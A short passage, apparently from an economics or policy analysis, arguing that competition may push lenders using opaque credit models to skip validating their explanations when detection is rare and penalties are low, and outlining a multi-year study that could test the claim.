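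The payoffs give more support to the narrower claim that competition would favour untested explanations over tested ones when detection is rare and penalties are low. Under those conditions, lenders that already use opaque models earn slightly more if they skip validation. This claim could hold even if competition had no effect on the choice between opaque and interpretable models. To test either claim, researchers would need to follow many lenders for several years, record what kind of model each used and whether it validated its reasons, and compare their growth and survival after allowing for size and type of borrower. Supervisors already see some of this information when they examine lenders.
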